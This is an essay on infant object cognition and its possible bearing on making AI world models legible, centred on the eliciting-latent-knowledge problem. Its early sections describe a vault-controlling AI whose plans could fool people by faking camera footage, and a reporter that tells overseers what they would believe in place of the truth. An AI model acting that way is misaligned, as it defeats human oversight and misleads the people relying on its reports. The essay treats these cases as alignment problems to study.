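# What infant object cognition suggests about making AI world models legible to humans

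## The problem of reading a learned world model, and the proposal from infancy

A world model is the part of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that represents how things are and predicts what will happen next. Engineers can write one by hand, such as the physics simulator in a robot's planning software, or a neural network can acquire one in training. A network that has to predict the next seconds of a video will do better if its internal activity carries information about the filmed scene, so training may put that information there, in whatever form lowers the prediction error. Nobody chooses that form, and a person who looks inside the network finds long lists of unlabeled numbers. Definitions of a world model vary. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) includes the effects of a system's own actions, whereas Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for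 a Neural Network to Learn*, require only that a network represent the current state of the world.

Developmental psychologists have found that infants, months before they speak, divide what they see into bodies that hold together, move on continuous paths and affect each other by touch. Adults keep this division and rely on it in much of their ordinary speech. This finding may bear on the missing labels. If a trained AI system divided the world in a similar way, people might find its world model easier to translate into their own concepts.

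### Ontology, legibility and priors

In AI research, an ontology is the set of things and properties that a mind or model uses to represent the world. Two very different ontologies can fit the same facts. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the example of a diamond in a guarded room. A person who thinks "the diamond is on the pedestal" represents the diamond as a single thing with a location. A predictive model may instead store what occupies each position (x, y, z). None of its variables is about the diamond, but together they determine where the diamond is. To translate from the model's ontology to the person's, one searches the positions for the diamond and checks whether it is on the pedestal.

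That is easy because the example states what each variable means. With a trained network, people have to work this out themselves. A world model is legible when people can map its internal variables onto human concepts reliably enough to answer human questions. By this standard, a model could be legible about diamonds and opaque about everything else it computes.

A learner's prior is whatever makes it favour some hypotheses over others independently of the data. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026) points out that AI researchers tend to call this "inductive bias", while statisticians tend to call it a "prior". A neural network's architecture and training give it priors, whether or not anyone intended them. Priors matter most when two hypotheses fit the data equally well, as happens when researchers try to make a world model answer questions.

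### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues published their report through the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that works on making AI systems do what people intend. Its main example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. The owner cannot operate all this machinery, so an AI does. The core of the AI is a predictor. Given a camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, this model predicts the video the camera will record if the vault carries out those actions. People judge which predicted videos look good, and a search procedure looks for action sequences whose predicted videos people would approve.

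Such a search can go wrong even if nothing malfunctions, because some action sequences produce a reassuring video by swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera. The owner could install more cameras, but a sufficiently capable search may find plans that defeat those too. Christiano and colleagues consider it dangerous for people to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

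The predictor probably contains the information the owner lacks, because it could hardly predict what a doctored camera will show without taking the doctoring into account. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it knows, including what its overseers cannot check. Christiano and colleagues do not formally define "knows", but their informal criteria include that some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact in question and that the model predicts better because of it.

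An obvious first attempt is to add a reporter, a part of the network that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions about what that computation represents. People can train the reporter on scenes they understand, for example by letting a weak AI that tampers only clumsily run the vault, and labeling the answers themselves. They hope that a reporter that always answers correctly on easy scenes will also answer correctly on hard ones.

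Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both earn the perfect record. For simplicity they suppose that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, i.e. a web of variables in which the probability of each depends on a few others. The direct translator takes the values that the predictor has inferred, converts them into values for the person's variables, and answers from those. The human simulator takes over only the video and the action sequence. It then works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer. Suppose the question is whether the diamond is on the pedestal:

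| Scene | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it after faking the camera image | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can correctly label the first two scenes but not the third. Where they can label correctly, a careful viewer's belief matches the truth, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss (the error score that training reduces). These labels therefore don't favour the direct translator. If people sometimes mislabel a scene, the labels favour the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake.

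*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) has since formalised this worry as a theorem. If an evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances, any training strategy that is indifferent between equally capable agents may produce a simulator of the evaluator instead of an honest agent. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a learner can predict, every fully capable agent is a simulator of the evaluator. Both results concern training that rewards an agent only for its answers. They do not cover strategies that examine the network's internal computation or start from a prior in favour of honest reporters, so a proposal about the structure of world models would have to rely on one of these exceptions.

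Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for the part of ELK in which the learned model performs probabilistic inference over unfamiliar variables and the main challenge is to work out how those variables correspond to human concepts. They were unsure how much of the remaining difficulty of ELK it made up, and said that 50% and 5% were both possible. Friedl and colleagues set it aside by assuming that the developers and the agent share one set of variables. They concede that this assumption hides a difficulty, since it is unclear what an honest answer would be about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's own model.

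One of ARC's examples is close to the study of infants. An AI describes the world as fundamental fields in constant change, and a person asks it, "is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" If the chair has stayed where it was, the AI should answer yes. If someone replaced it with a lookalike at 7:05, the AI would be wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. But a description of fields doesn't mark out the chair as one thing that lasts from 7:05 to 7:06. People find the question easy because they follow objects through time, which they start doing before they can talk.

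### The argument in four premises

The proposal from infancy, set out as an argument, has four premises:

1. Infants divide the world into bodies by a few principles before they have language.
2. This common division helps people learn one another's words.
3. An AI world model can have the same division, because training produces it or because builders impose it.
4. If it does, people can map their questions onto its variables, and they can tell the mapping apart from an imitation of human answers.

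Such a world model would then be legible, at least for questions about objects. This argument is pieced together from developmental psychology, the philosophy of language, machine learning and the work on ELK, and none of the works discussed here contains all of it. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) probably comes closest. It argues for giving AI systems the concepts that people use before trying to give them human values, because mutual understanding depends on a shared conceptual structure, and fluent use of the same words does not establish that the structure is there.

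The main source for the claim about infants is Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist at Harvard. Her *Précis of What Babies Know* (2024) argues that human beings start life with at least six automatic, unconscious systems of core knowledge, one of which represents objects. She describes core knowledge as "our species' most basic common ground". The timing fits the premise, since researchers have found some of the relevant abilities in newborns, and infants do not confidently master the meanings of common words until about 14 months. Researchers dispute whether the object principles are innate, but the premise as worded requires only that they come before language.

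Spelke also takes up a suggestion by the cognitive scientists Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum that the infant's object system is like the physics engine of a video game. At each step, the engine holds a list of objects, each with a size, a rough shape, a mass, a position and a motion, and computes where they will be at the next step. On this account, an infant has a world model in much the same sense as an AI system does, and the variables in the infant's model are properties of objects from the start.

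The second premise answers a puzzle about language. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "temporal stage of a rabbit", and whatever the speaker does will fit all of these. The engineer who has to choose between the direct translator and the human simulator faces a similar problem, because the evidence fits more than one hypothesis. Yet children learn words from a handful of examples. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, infer that nearly all the work of picking out possible referents must happen before the child hears the word. On this view, the child already has a prior, and communication succeeds because the adult has a similar one.

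It is unclear how much of that prior is the division into bodies. Spelke reports that infants' first words tend to be about things that core knowledge covers, such as "apple", "hands" and "feet", although they also include "bye-bye". The overlap is suggestive, but it does not show that the division into bodies is what helps infants learn these words, or that it would help anyone learn more than a basic vocabulary. An Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist presumably started out with the same infant physics, yet in an example from Rane and colleagues, they share the word "motion" and cannot have a productive discussion about it.

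The fourth premise makes two claims, and one could be true without the other. One is that a mapping exists, and a mathematical result bears on it. Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observations using different hidden variables. If each agent's variables fully account for what the separate parts of the observations have in common, Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's may be, if and only if each part of the observations is enough on its own to determine her variable. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, which can be determined from any large enough chunk of the gas. An object in steady view across many frames of video seems like a fair candidate for such a variable, but the diamond behind a faked camera image does not, because the frames recorded after the tampering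 do not determine whether it is there.

Even if a mapping exists, it may be hard to distinguish from an imitation. Friedl and colleagues prove that training on answers alone can end in a simulator even when the agent and its developers have the same variables, which is more than the infant proposal promises. A shared division into bodies could therefore help people single out the direct translator only through what they can see or build inside the network.

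### Behaving, representing and being readable

The premise that an AI world model can divide the world into objects as infants do combines three separate claims: that a model may behave as if there were objects, that it may represent objects, and that people may be able to read the representation.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Training Object Permanence in World Models* that recent video generators still make objects vanish behind a screen and reappear in impossible places, or pass through solid barriers. They built 150 types of animated scene, many based on infant experiments, and trained a 16-billion-parameter video model on the resulting clips. On a test of 300 scenes, 20 people compared the continuations produced by 14 models without knowing which model had made which. The newly trained model came third, behind two commercial systems in a statistical tie. Builders can evidently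 improve this behaviour by deliberate training. But the raters saw only videos, so we can't infer from their preferences which variables the network uses to produce them.

Good behaviour would not settle the matter even if it were perfect. Li and colleagues point out that a lookup table of move sequences could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe, and that it would be unhelpful to credit the table with a model of the game. Their own criterion concerns the inside of the network. Write w for the state of the world, α(w) for the data that a camera or other instrument records, and f for the first stage of the network's computation, so that f(α(w)) is the network's internal state. Let φ(w) be a simplified description of the world; for a robot vacuum cleaner in a living room, it might be the robot's position on a floor plan. The network contains a world model of that kind if there is a function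 g such that

g(f(α(w))) = φ(w),

at least to a good approximation, where both g and φ are simple. Without the demand for simplicity the criterion would be empty, since a complicated enough g could extract almost anything. In practice g is often a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a given property from a network's internal activity. Li and colleagues add further checks, e.g. that an equally simple function could not have read the property straight from the raw data.

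A network may also contain a representation that it never uses. Part of its internal state could encode the floor plan while later computation draws only on the rest. To rule this out, researchers change the representation and check whether the output changes. In a network that predicted the text of product reviews, one neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote favourable text when researchers fixed the neuron's value at one and unfavourable text when they fixed it at zero, so the neuron did affect the output.

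To read the model, somebody must also find g and have grounds for trusting it where no one can check the answer. The researcher can check the robot's model by looking at the living room. In the SmartVault, people can label only the scenes they understand, so a probe that fits those labels might have found the variable for "the diamond is on the pedestal" or one for "a person would think that the diamond is on the pedestal". Christiano and colleagues raise the second possibility even for the simplest case, in which a single neuron carries the answer, and suggest that examining how the neuron relates to others might rule it out.

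## What infants treat as an object: cohesion, continuity and contact

For decades, the best-known evidence seemed to count against the premise that infants divide the world into bodies. The psychologist Jean Piaget noticed that babies younger than about nine months don't try to lift a cloth they have seen fall over a toy, although they can lift cloths and grasp toys. He concluded that for young infants, an object stops existing when it goes out of sight. Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, gives another explanation. Pulling away a cloth to grasp a toy requires combining two actions on two objects, which infants also begin to do at about nine months. To find out what younger infants expect of objects, researchers needed a measure that requires almost no skill with the hands, and they settled on looking time.

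### Measuring expectations by looking time

In a habituation experiment, an infant sits in front of a small stage and watches the same event repeatedly. Each trial ends when the infant has looked away for two seconds. Looking times fall as the event becomes familiar. Once the total over three consecutive trials has dropped to half its starting level, the experimenter alternates two test displays. Infants tend to look longer at whatever seems newer to them, so the experimenter chooses displays that will seem more or less new depending on how the infant understood the original event. Infants might simply find one display more attractive, so a control group sees the same displays without the relevant preparation. The observers who time the looks watch the infant through peepholes and don't know which display is on the stage.

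A violation-of-expectation experiment compares how long infants look at a possible event and an impossible one. If they look longer at the impossible event, and a control group has no such preference when nothing impossible happens, researchers infer that the event went against something the infants expected. These experiments often begin with habituation, but Baillargeon explains in *Infants' understanding of the physical world* that it serves only to introduce infants to the set-up, whereas in a habituation experiment it gives them the standard for judging what is new. Researchers disagree about how much understanding a longer look implies, but at a minimum it shows that infants can tell the two events apart.

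### The principles stated exactly

Spelke (1994), in *Initial knowledge*, gives three principles for the motion of inanimate objects. Each covers two constraints:

| Principle | Definition | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | A moving object stays connected and keeps its boundaries | An object coming apart; two objects merging |
| Continuity | A moving object follows exactly one connected path through space and time | An object jumping from place to place; two objects passing through each other |
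| Contact | Objects affect each other's motion if and only if they touch | An object moving another at a distance; a collision that has no effect |

In *Principles of Object Perception*, Spelke (1990) defined cohesion in terms of points on surfaces. Two points on visible surfaces belong to the same object if and only if an unbroken chain of neighbouring surface points connects them and those neighbours stay neighbours as the surfaces move. Two surfaces therefore belong to different objects if there is a gap between them or one slides along the other, but a change of colour does not divide a surface into two objects.

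Continuity follows if we add two assumptions. The first is that infants represent each surface point as moving continuously. Since an object's points must stay linked for as long as the infant observes them, the object cannot temporarily stop existing, and it must move on a connected path. The second is that infants represent at most one surface point at any location. Two objects in the same place would then share a point, which is impossible because there can be no boundary between a point and itself. The contact principle does not follow from this derivation. The 1990 account adds a separate principle that objects do not act on each other at a distance.

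### A rod behind a block

Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, tested what infants perceive when the middle of an object is hidden. In their first experiment, 16 infants, on average just under four months old, watched a black rod slide from side to side behind a block that covered its centre. After the infants had habituated, the block was removed and they saw either a complete rod or two pieces with a gap where the block had been. The complete rod should seem new to infants who had perceived two separate objects, and the two pieces should seem new to those who had perceived a single rod.

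Kellman and Spelke subtracted each infant's looking time on the last habituation trial from the looking time on the first trial with each test display. The average increases, in seconds, were as follows:

| What the infants had watched | Complete rod | Broken rod |
|---|---|---|
| Both ends moving together behind the block | 0.6 | 32.2 |
| Only the top end moving | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| A rod at rest behind the block | 3.5 | 4.6 |

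The infants who had seen the ends move together treated the complete rod as familiar and looked longer at the broken one. The effect came mostly from the first pair of test trials and was gone by the second. For half of the infants, the "rod" behind the block was actually two aligned pieces. If those infants took it for one rod, they were wrong, as an adult would have been.

The rod's aligned ends and uniform colour were not enough to make infants see it as a single object when it was at rest. They did not see two short rods either. Another group that had seen the rod at rest looked 6.7 seconds longer at two pieces separated by a gap wider than the block, but did not look longer at a complete rod. Kellman and Spelke conclude that these infants saw the rod continue behind the block but had no definite impression of how it continued.

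Inferring a single rod from the common motion of two ends requires both cohesion and the assumption that separate things do not move each other at a distance. Without that assumption, the ends could belong to two separate objects moving in step. Textbooks tend to treat this as the founding experiment for cohesion, but it is also evidence for part of the contact principle.

### A rotating screen and an empty gap

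For continuity, the best-known experiment uses a screen hinged to the floor of the stage. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, introduced it, and Baillargeon then tried it with younger infants. The infants first got used to a screen that swung through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until it lay flat on the other side. Then a yellow box with a clown's face stood behind the screen. In the possible event the screen rose, hid the box and stopped at 112 degrees, where it would have met the box. In the impossible event it went on through the full 180 degrees, while an experimenter secretly lowered the box out of the way. The impossible event thus contained the movement that the infants already knew. Baillargeon recorded these average looking times, in seconds:

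| Infants | Screen turns 180° | Screen stops at 112° |
|---|---|---|
| 4½ months, box present | 29.2 | 17.7 |
| 4½ months, no box | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 3½ months, box present, quick to habituate | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| 3½ months, box present, slow to habituate | 23.5 | 27.7 |

The older infants clearly preferred the full rotation only when a box should have blocked it. The younger infants showed no difference overall, and Baillargeon separated quick from slow habituators only after noticing two patterns in the data, which is a reason for caution. She then repeated the experiment with 24 more infants of about three and a half months, using a Mr. Potato Head toy in place of the box, and found the same split. Quick habituators looked for 22.0 seconds at the impossible event and 14.2 at the possible one, while slow habituators showed no reliable difference. The slow group was also fussier during the test,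 so it is hard to know whether they lacked the expectation or were tired. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, attribute looking in this task to preferences for novel and familiar events rather than to any expectation about the hidden box.

The rotating screen tests whether infants think two objects can be in the same place. In *Spatiotemporal continuity, smoothness of motion and object identity in infancy*, Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1995) tested the other half of continuity, that an object cannot get from one place to another without passing through the space between them. Their first experiment had 24 infants of about four months. One group watched a cylinder pass behind a narrow screen, cross a 10-centimetre gap in full view, pass behind a second screen and come back. Another group saw a cylinder go behind the first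 screen and, two seconds later, an identical cylinder come out from behind the second, with nothing appearing in the gap. Adults who watched these events reported one object in the first case and two in the second. The infants then saw the stage without screens, with either one cylinder travelling the whole way or two cylinders each staying on its own side. A control group saw only these test displays.

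Spelke describes two runs of this study. In the earlier run, infants who had seen the cylinder cross the gap treated the single cylinder as more familiar, and infants who had seen an empty gap treated the pair as more familiar. In the later run, which added the control group, infants who had seen the empty gap looked longer at the single cylinder than the controls did, but infants who had seen the cylinder cross the gap did not differ from the controls. So the evidence that infants infer two objects from a broken path is better than the evidence that they infer one object from an unbroken path.

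Infants apply continuity even earlier in a simpler scene. Baillargeon describes an experiment that Spelke and colleagues published in 1992, in which a ball rolled behind a screen towards a tall box in its way. When the screen was lifted, infants of two and a half months looked longer if the ball was beyond the box than if it was resting against it.

### Launching, and collisions out of sight

Leslie and Keeble (1987), whose experiment Baillargeon also describes, showed six-month-olds a film in which a red brick moved up to a green brick and touched it, and the green brick immediately moved off. Adults see the red brick launch the green one. Other infants saw a version with a half-second pause between the touch and the green brick's departure, which does not look like launching to adults. After habituation, each infant saw the same film backwards. Running either film backwards reverses the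 order and direction of the movements, but with the immediate launch it also changes which brick acts on which. If infants noticed only movements, both groups should have been equally interested in the reversal. The infants who saw the launch reversed looked reliably longer than those who saw the delayed version reversed.

Since the bricks touched in both films, this result concerns the perception of causes more than the need for contact. An older experiment by Ball (1973), which Spelke reports, isolates contact better. One object moved behind a screen, and then a second object, half hidden at the far side, started moving in the same direction. Adults infer that the first hit the second. After infants lost interest in this event, they saw the objects without the screen. The first object either struck the second or stopped short of it. Infants who had seen the partly hidden event looked longer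 than controls when the first object stopped short, as if they too had inferred a collision. Van de Walle, Woodward and Phillips replicated this result in 1993.

By two and a half months, according to Baillargeon, infants expect a toy bug on wheels to move when a rolling cylinder hits it and to stay still otherwise. Between five and a half and six and a half months, they begin to expect a larger cylinder to send the bug farther. At about eight months, they make an exception for a box that is taller than it is wide, which they expect to stay put when something hits it. Baillargeon attributes this to infants of this age pulling themselves up on table legs and cot bars.

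### What young infants leave out

The principles are informative because infants do not seem to expect the world to be regular in every way. Spelke, Katz and colleagues (1994), in *Early knowledge of object motion*, rolled a ball diagonally across a small table and under a screen that covered the far half. When the screen lifted, the ball lay either in the corner straight ahead or in a corner it could have reached only by turning 90 degrees. On a scale from −3 to +3, adults rated the straight path 2.83 for naturalness and the bent paths about −2.5. Infants did not look longer at the bent outcome at either age tested. Those aged four and a half months gave it only 42.5% of their looking, probably because the ball lay in a corner they had got used to, and twelve-month-olds gave it 47.4%.

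To check that the infants could follow these events, Spelke and colleagues put a barrier on the same table that the ball would have to pass through to reach one corner. Six-month-olds spent 56.5% of their looking time on the impossible outcome, and ten-month-olds spent 59.3%. These preferences are modest but differ reliably from those of comparable infants in the bent-path experiments. A further experiment suggested that infants begin to expect straight motion at eight to ten months.

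Young infants' eyes follow a moving object along a smooth path, and from about four months they reach for where a smoothly moving object is going to be. They can evidently use smoothness to guide an action, even though they aren't struck by its absence. Spelke proposes that early knowledge consists of the most reliable constraints rather than the most obvious ones. Continuity is more reliable than smoothness because every object of everyday size moves continuously, while unseen forces constantly make objects speed up, slow down and turn.

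The contrast between continuity and smoothness may be less sharp than these experiments suggest. When Spelke and colleagues varied how long an object stayed behind one wide screen, four-month-olds did not infer a second object from a mismatch between its speed and its time out of sight. In *Infants use of speed information to individuate objects in occlusion events*, Wilcox and Schweinle (2003) got the same negative result at four months with one procedure, but a positive result from young infants with a more sensitive one. They conclude that speed is fundamental to how infants tell objects apart. It is safer to say that continuity guides young infants more strongly than smoothness does.

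Young infants also seem to make little use of colour and shape in judging where one object ends and another begins. In *Gestalt relations and object perception*, Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues (1993) used foam shapes that adults see either as one object or as two stacked objects of different colours and outlines. A hand grasped the top and lifted it, and either the whole shape rose or only the top half did. Adults expected the two-coloured shapes to separate. Three-month-olds looked longer, relative to controls, when a shape came apart, even if it was two-coloured. For the two-coloured shapes, they spent 57.8% of their looking time on the separated halves, compared with 41.3% in the control group. At five and nine months, colour and form had only a weak effect. Spelke, von Hofsten and Kestenbaum (1989) likewise describe evidence that three-month-olds treat two touching objects at rest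 as a single unit, even when the objects differ in colour and texture and their edges don't line up.

Spelke cites experiments in which infants detect colour differences, symmetry and aligned edges, sometimes in the same displays that they fail to divide by those properties. Infants therefore register them but don't use them to decide where one body ends and another begins.

### Sand, crackers, shadows, magnets and people

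A pile of sand has an outline like an object's, but nothing holds it together. Huntley-Fenner, Carey and Solimando (2002), in *Objects Are Individuals but Stuff Doesn't Count*, compared sand with a solid object made to look like a pile of sand. Eight-month-olds who saw two of the solid objects go behind a screen looked longer if only one was there when the screen was removed. When the experimenters poured two piles of sand instead, infants of the same age did not look longer at a single pile, even if the piles had been poured behind two separate screens. The two displays could look the same at the end, but the sand and the solid objects had moved differently.

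Infants know something about substances that flow. Hespos, Ferry and Rips (2009), in *Five-Month-Old Infants Have Different Expectations for Solids and Liquids*, let infants watch a glass of blue water tilt. The infants later looked longer if the glass contained a solid that looked like the water. So infants pay attention to material that isn't a body, but they seem unable to keep count of it as they do with bodies.

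In *Cohesion as a Constraint on Object Persistence in Infancy*, Cheries, Mitroff and colleagues (2008) had infants of ten and twelve months choose between two containers of crackers. An experimenter put the crackers in one by one, and the infants usually crawled to the container with more. If the experimenter broke one of the crackers in two in front of them, they no longer chose reliably. Control conditions ruled out the amounts of cracker and the hand movements as explanations. Breaking the cracker apparently disrupted the infants' record of it, although an adult could still have easily said how much was in each container.

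Van de Walle (1998) points out that shadows violate all three principles. The shadow of a hand moves with the hand, which it doesn't touch, and slides over the table, which it does touch. At the edge of the table it jumps to the floor. Two shadows can cross and merge. A shadow is therefore not a body, yet infants extend their expectations about objects to shadows and are wrong about them. This suggests that the principles have two separable roles. They determine which things infants keep track of and what infants expect those things to do. Infants don't start tracking sand, but they do make predictions about shadows, and those predictions fail.

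Two magnets can slide toward each other across a table before they touch, which violates the contact principle even though each magnet is cohesive and moves continuously. The principles describe expectations, which can be useful most of the time and still be wrong. Enough film of magnets would give a predictive model good evidence against the contact principle, but much less against continuity.

People can affect each other without touching, as when one calls to another, so the contact principle does not hold between them. Spelke reports that infants do not expect one person to touch another in order to affect what the other does. But infants do expect a person to touch an ordinary object in order to change it. Kominsky, Li and Carey (2022), in *Infants Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions*, cite evidence that three-month-olds are surprised if a person reaches for an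 object and the object changes without being touched.

The principles also do not separate some ordinary objects. A horse and its rider touch and move together, so under the principles they count as one body while the rider stays on. Spelke accepts this and suggests that people tell the two apart by recognising kinds of things. The principles still help by ruling out absurd candidates, such as an object made up of the horse's moving leg and the ground beneath it.

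### One principle, or a part of vision

Baillargeon (2008), in *Innate Ideas Revisited*, proposes that cohesion and continuity follow from a single principle of persistence: objects persist, as they are, in time and space. This rules out an object falling apart, because it would not stay as it is, or jumping from one place to another, because it would not exist in between. The principle also goes beyond Spelke's by implying that an object should keep its size, shape and colour while out of sight.

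Young infants often fail to notice such changes. Baillargeon argues that this is because they can detect a violation only if they have recorded the relevant information about the event. Her earlier experiments suggest how little they record at first. She reports that infants of two and a half months were surprised when a toy mouse passed behind two screens without appearing between them. They were not surprised when a narrow strip joined the screens at the top, although the mouse should have been just as visible below the strip. Apparently they took the joined screens for a single object and expected whatever was behind it to be hidden. By three months they were surprised here too, and by three and a half months they took the height of the hidden object into account. On this view, infants apply the same principle throughout, but to increasingly detailed descriptions of events. The view needs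 independent evidence of what infants record at each age, because otherwise any failure could be explained by assuming that they hadn't recorded the relevant information.

Scholl and Leslie (1999), in *Explaining the Infant's Object Concept*, doubt that infants hold beliefs about objects. They attribute the infant results to mid-level vision, the stage of visual processing after the detection of edges and colours and before the recognition of things as cups or dogs. At this stage, the visual system attaches an index to each of a few things and keeps it on the same thing as it moves. Principles such as continuity would then describe how the indexes behave, and infants would not believe in them, just as adults do not believe in the rules their visual system uses to judge depth.

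Experiments with adults give this account much of its support. In a tracking task, adults follow several dots among identical ones. Scholl and Pylyshyn (1999) found that they can do this when the dots pass behind barriers, but not when the dots shrink to nothing and grow back at the same places and times. VanMarle and Scholl (2003), in *Attentive Tracking of Objects Versus Substances*, found that adults have great difficulty following things that pour from one place to the next. Adults know that sand can pour, yet their tracking fails in much the same circumstances as infants' counting, which suggests that the two have something in common.

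Infants apply similar principles to what they feel, which is a problem for the account. Spelke describes an experiment in which four-month-olds held two rings, one in each hand, hidden under a cloth. For some infants the rings moved independently, and for others a hidden link made them move together. The infants then saw connected and separate rings, and they looked longer at the display that did not match what they had felt. They had taken rings that moved together to be a single object, as they had with the rod. Spelke admits that touch and vision could have separate mechanisms that follow the same rules, but a single mechanism is the simpler hypothesis, and it could not belong to vision alone. Infants also appear to infer a collision behind a screen, which seems to go beyond following things with attention.

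The dispute affects what follows from the claim that infants divide the world into bodies before they speak, but not the claim itself. If the division belongs to attention, it need not have the same content as the concepts people later put into words.

### The limit of about three

Infants can track only a few objects at once. In *The Representations Underlying Infants' Choice of More*, Feigenson, Carey and Hauser (2002) had infants of ten and twelve months choose between two containers of crackers. The infants chose two crackers over one and three over two, but they chose at random between three and four, two and four, and three and six.

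Infants' failure to compare two crackers with four is informative because four is twice two, just as two is twice one, so a rough sense of quantity based on ratios should have handled both pairs equally well. Infants seem to keep track of each cracker separately, up to about three in any one container, and to be unable to make the comparison when there are more. Adults in tracking experiments do only slightly better, with a limit of about four moving items. These limits apply to how many objects a person can keep in mind at once and don't affect what counts as one object, so a machine could divide a scene into the same objects without having the same limit.

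### The bodies that adults reason about

Any translation of an AI's world model has to use adult concepts, and adults differ from four-month-olds. But Spelke argues that the infant principles remain at the centre of adult common sense, with later knowledge added around them. People never see an object violate continuity, so experience gives them no reason to abandon it. When something violates a principle, people tend not to count it as an object. Adults do not regard a shadow, for example, or the dust floating in a room, as a single material body.

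Adults add considerably to this, however. In the experiment with the foam shapes, they used colour and outline to find two objects where three-month-olds found one, and they easily tell the horse from the rider. A world model that represented only Spelke's bodies would give people no way to ask about either difference.

In other respects, adults use less detail than one might expect. In *An Approximate Representation of Objects Underlies Physical Reasoning*, Yichen Li, YingQiao Wang and colleagues (2023) distinguish an object's shape, the detailed form by which people recognise it, from its body, a simplified form they use to predict its motion, like the rough shapes in a video game's physics engine. They tested this with three tasks in which body and shape would lead to different responses. People judged whether one object caused another to move, estimated when two objects would collide,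 and looked for small changes in a scene.

Across the three tasks, people's responses fitted a body coarser than the object's true outline but finer than its convex hull, the shape of a rubber band stretched around it. For a C-shaped object, this would mean that part of the hollow counts as filled. A person who asks whether a ball touched the object may therefore mean a slightly different event from the one a geometrically exact model represents, even if both divide the scene into the same two objects.

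## How infants tell one object from two

Individuation means working out how many distinct objects an event involves. It goes together with judging numerical identity, which is whether an object is the very same one seen earlier. A viewer might trace the outline of every chair in a room (segmentation) and recognise each as a chair (categorisation) without knowing how many chairs had been there over the past minute. No picture of the room, however detailed, can show whether a chair in it is the one that was there a minute ago, because two chairs from one factory can look exactly alike, and a chair that someone has just painted is still the same chair.

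To say how many things there are, or whether something is the same one as before, people need a concept that specifies what to count. *Infants' Metaphysics* (Xu and Carey, 1996) gives the example of a pack of cards. The question "How many are there?" has no definite answer, because the pack contains 52 cards, four suits and billions of molecules. A sortal is a concept, such as "card", that settles what counts as one such thing and as the same one later. Identity can depend on which sortal is used. A caterpillar that turns into a butterfly is still the same animal but no longer the same caterpillar.

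Xu and Carey treat "object", in Spelke's sense of a body, as the most general sortal for material things. Its criteria come from the continuity principle and concern only space and time. More specific sortals add criteria that can overrule these. If a machine crushes a car, one can follow a single body continuously through the process, but at some point the car stops existing and a lump of metal and plastic takes its place.

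The object-first hypothesis is that infants have the sortal "object" before they have more specific ones such as "duck" or "cup". It is somewhat plausible because the same criteria apply to all bodies, whereas each kind has its own rules about change. A plant that is bigger than it was last month may be the same plant, but a bigger chair is a different chair. A hand can change shape much more than a toaster can. An infant who could already follow bodies by their paths could learn these rules by watching what happens to each body.

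### A duck, a ball and one screen

Earlier researchers had sent a toy rabbit behind a screen and brought a ball out from the other side. Even when infants were surprised, the result was ambiguous, because they might have been surprised that the rabbit had turned into a ball. Xu and Carey needed to find out how many objects the infants thought there were.

Xu and Carey first repeated the experiment with two screens and an empty gap on 10-month-olds, using toy ducks and foam balls. The infants looked for 9.3 seconds when the screens came away to show one object and 7.5 seconds when they showed two, so they could use the objects' paths to tell how many there were. Xu and Carey then replaced the two screens with a single wide one. A yellow rubber duck came out on one side and went back, and a white foam ball did the same on the other side, several times. The experimenter then turned the screen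 aside to reveal either both toys or only one. Other trials used a red truck and a blue elephant.

A second group saw the same events, except that at the start the experimenter brought out both toys together, one on each side of the screen, for about three seconds. A baseline group saw only the outcomes. In a later experiment, 12-month-olds saw pairs drawn from a ball, a bottle, a cup and a book, one at a time. Each row gives the average looking time of 16 infants, in seconds:

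| Infants | One object revealed | Two objects revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months, baseline | 8.3 | 11.7 |
| 10 months, toys seen one at a time | 7.3 | 10.3 |
| 10 months, toys first seen together | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 12 months, baseline | 8.1 | 11.5 |
| 12 months, toys seen one at a time | 8.7 | 7.7 |

Infants prefer looking at two different toys to looking at one, so the test is whether the events behind the screen weakened that preference. Among 10-month-olds who saw the toys one at a time, the preference did not weaken, and 15 of the 16 infants looked longer at two toys. Only 5 of the 16 who had first seen both toys together did. The 12-month-olds lost the preference without seeing both objects at once, while 10-month-olds tested with the same four objects kept it. Xu and Carey had expected the 10-month-olds to succeed.

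Xu and Carey tested whether the younger infants had overlooked the difference between the toys by leaving each toy in view until the infant looked away. Infants who saw one duck after another soon lost interest, but those who saw a duck and a ball in turn did not, so they must have noticed the difference. Longer exposure to familiar objects did not help infants tell that there were two. In an experiment with the bottle, ball, cup and book, infants watched until they were bored, and 9 of the 12 who had seen the objects one at a time still looked longer at two. Infants can evidently notice that an object differs from the last one without inferring that there are two.

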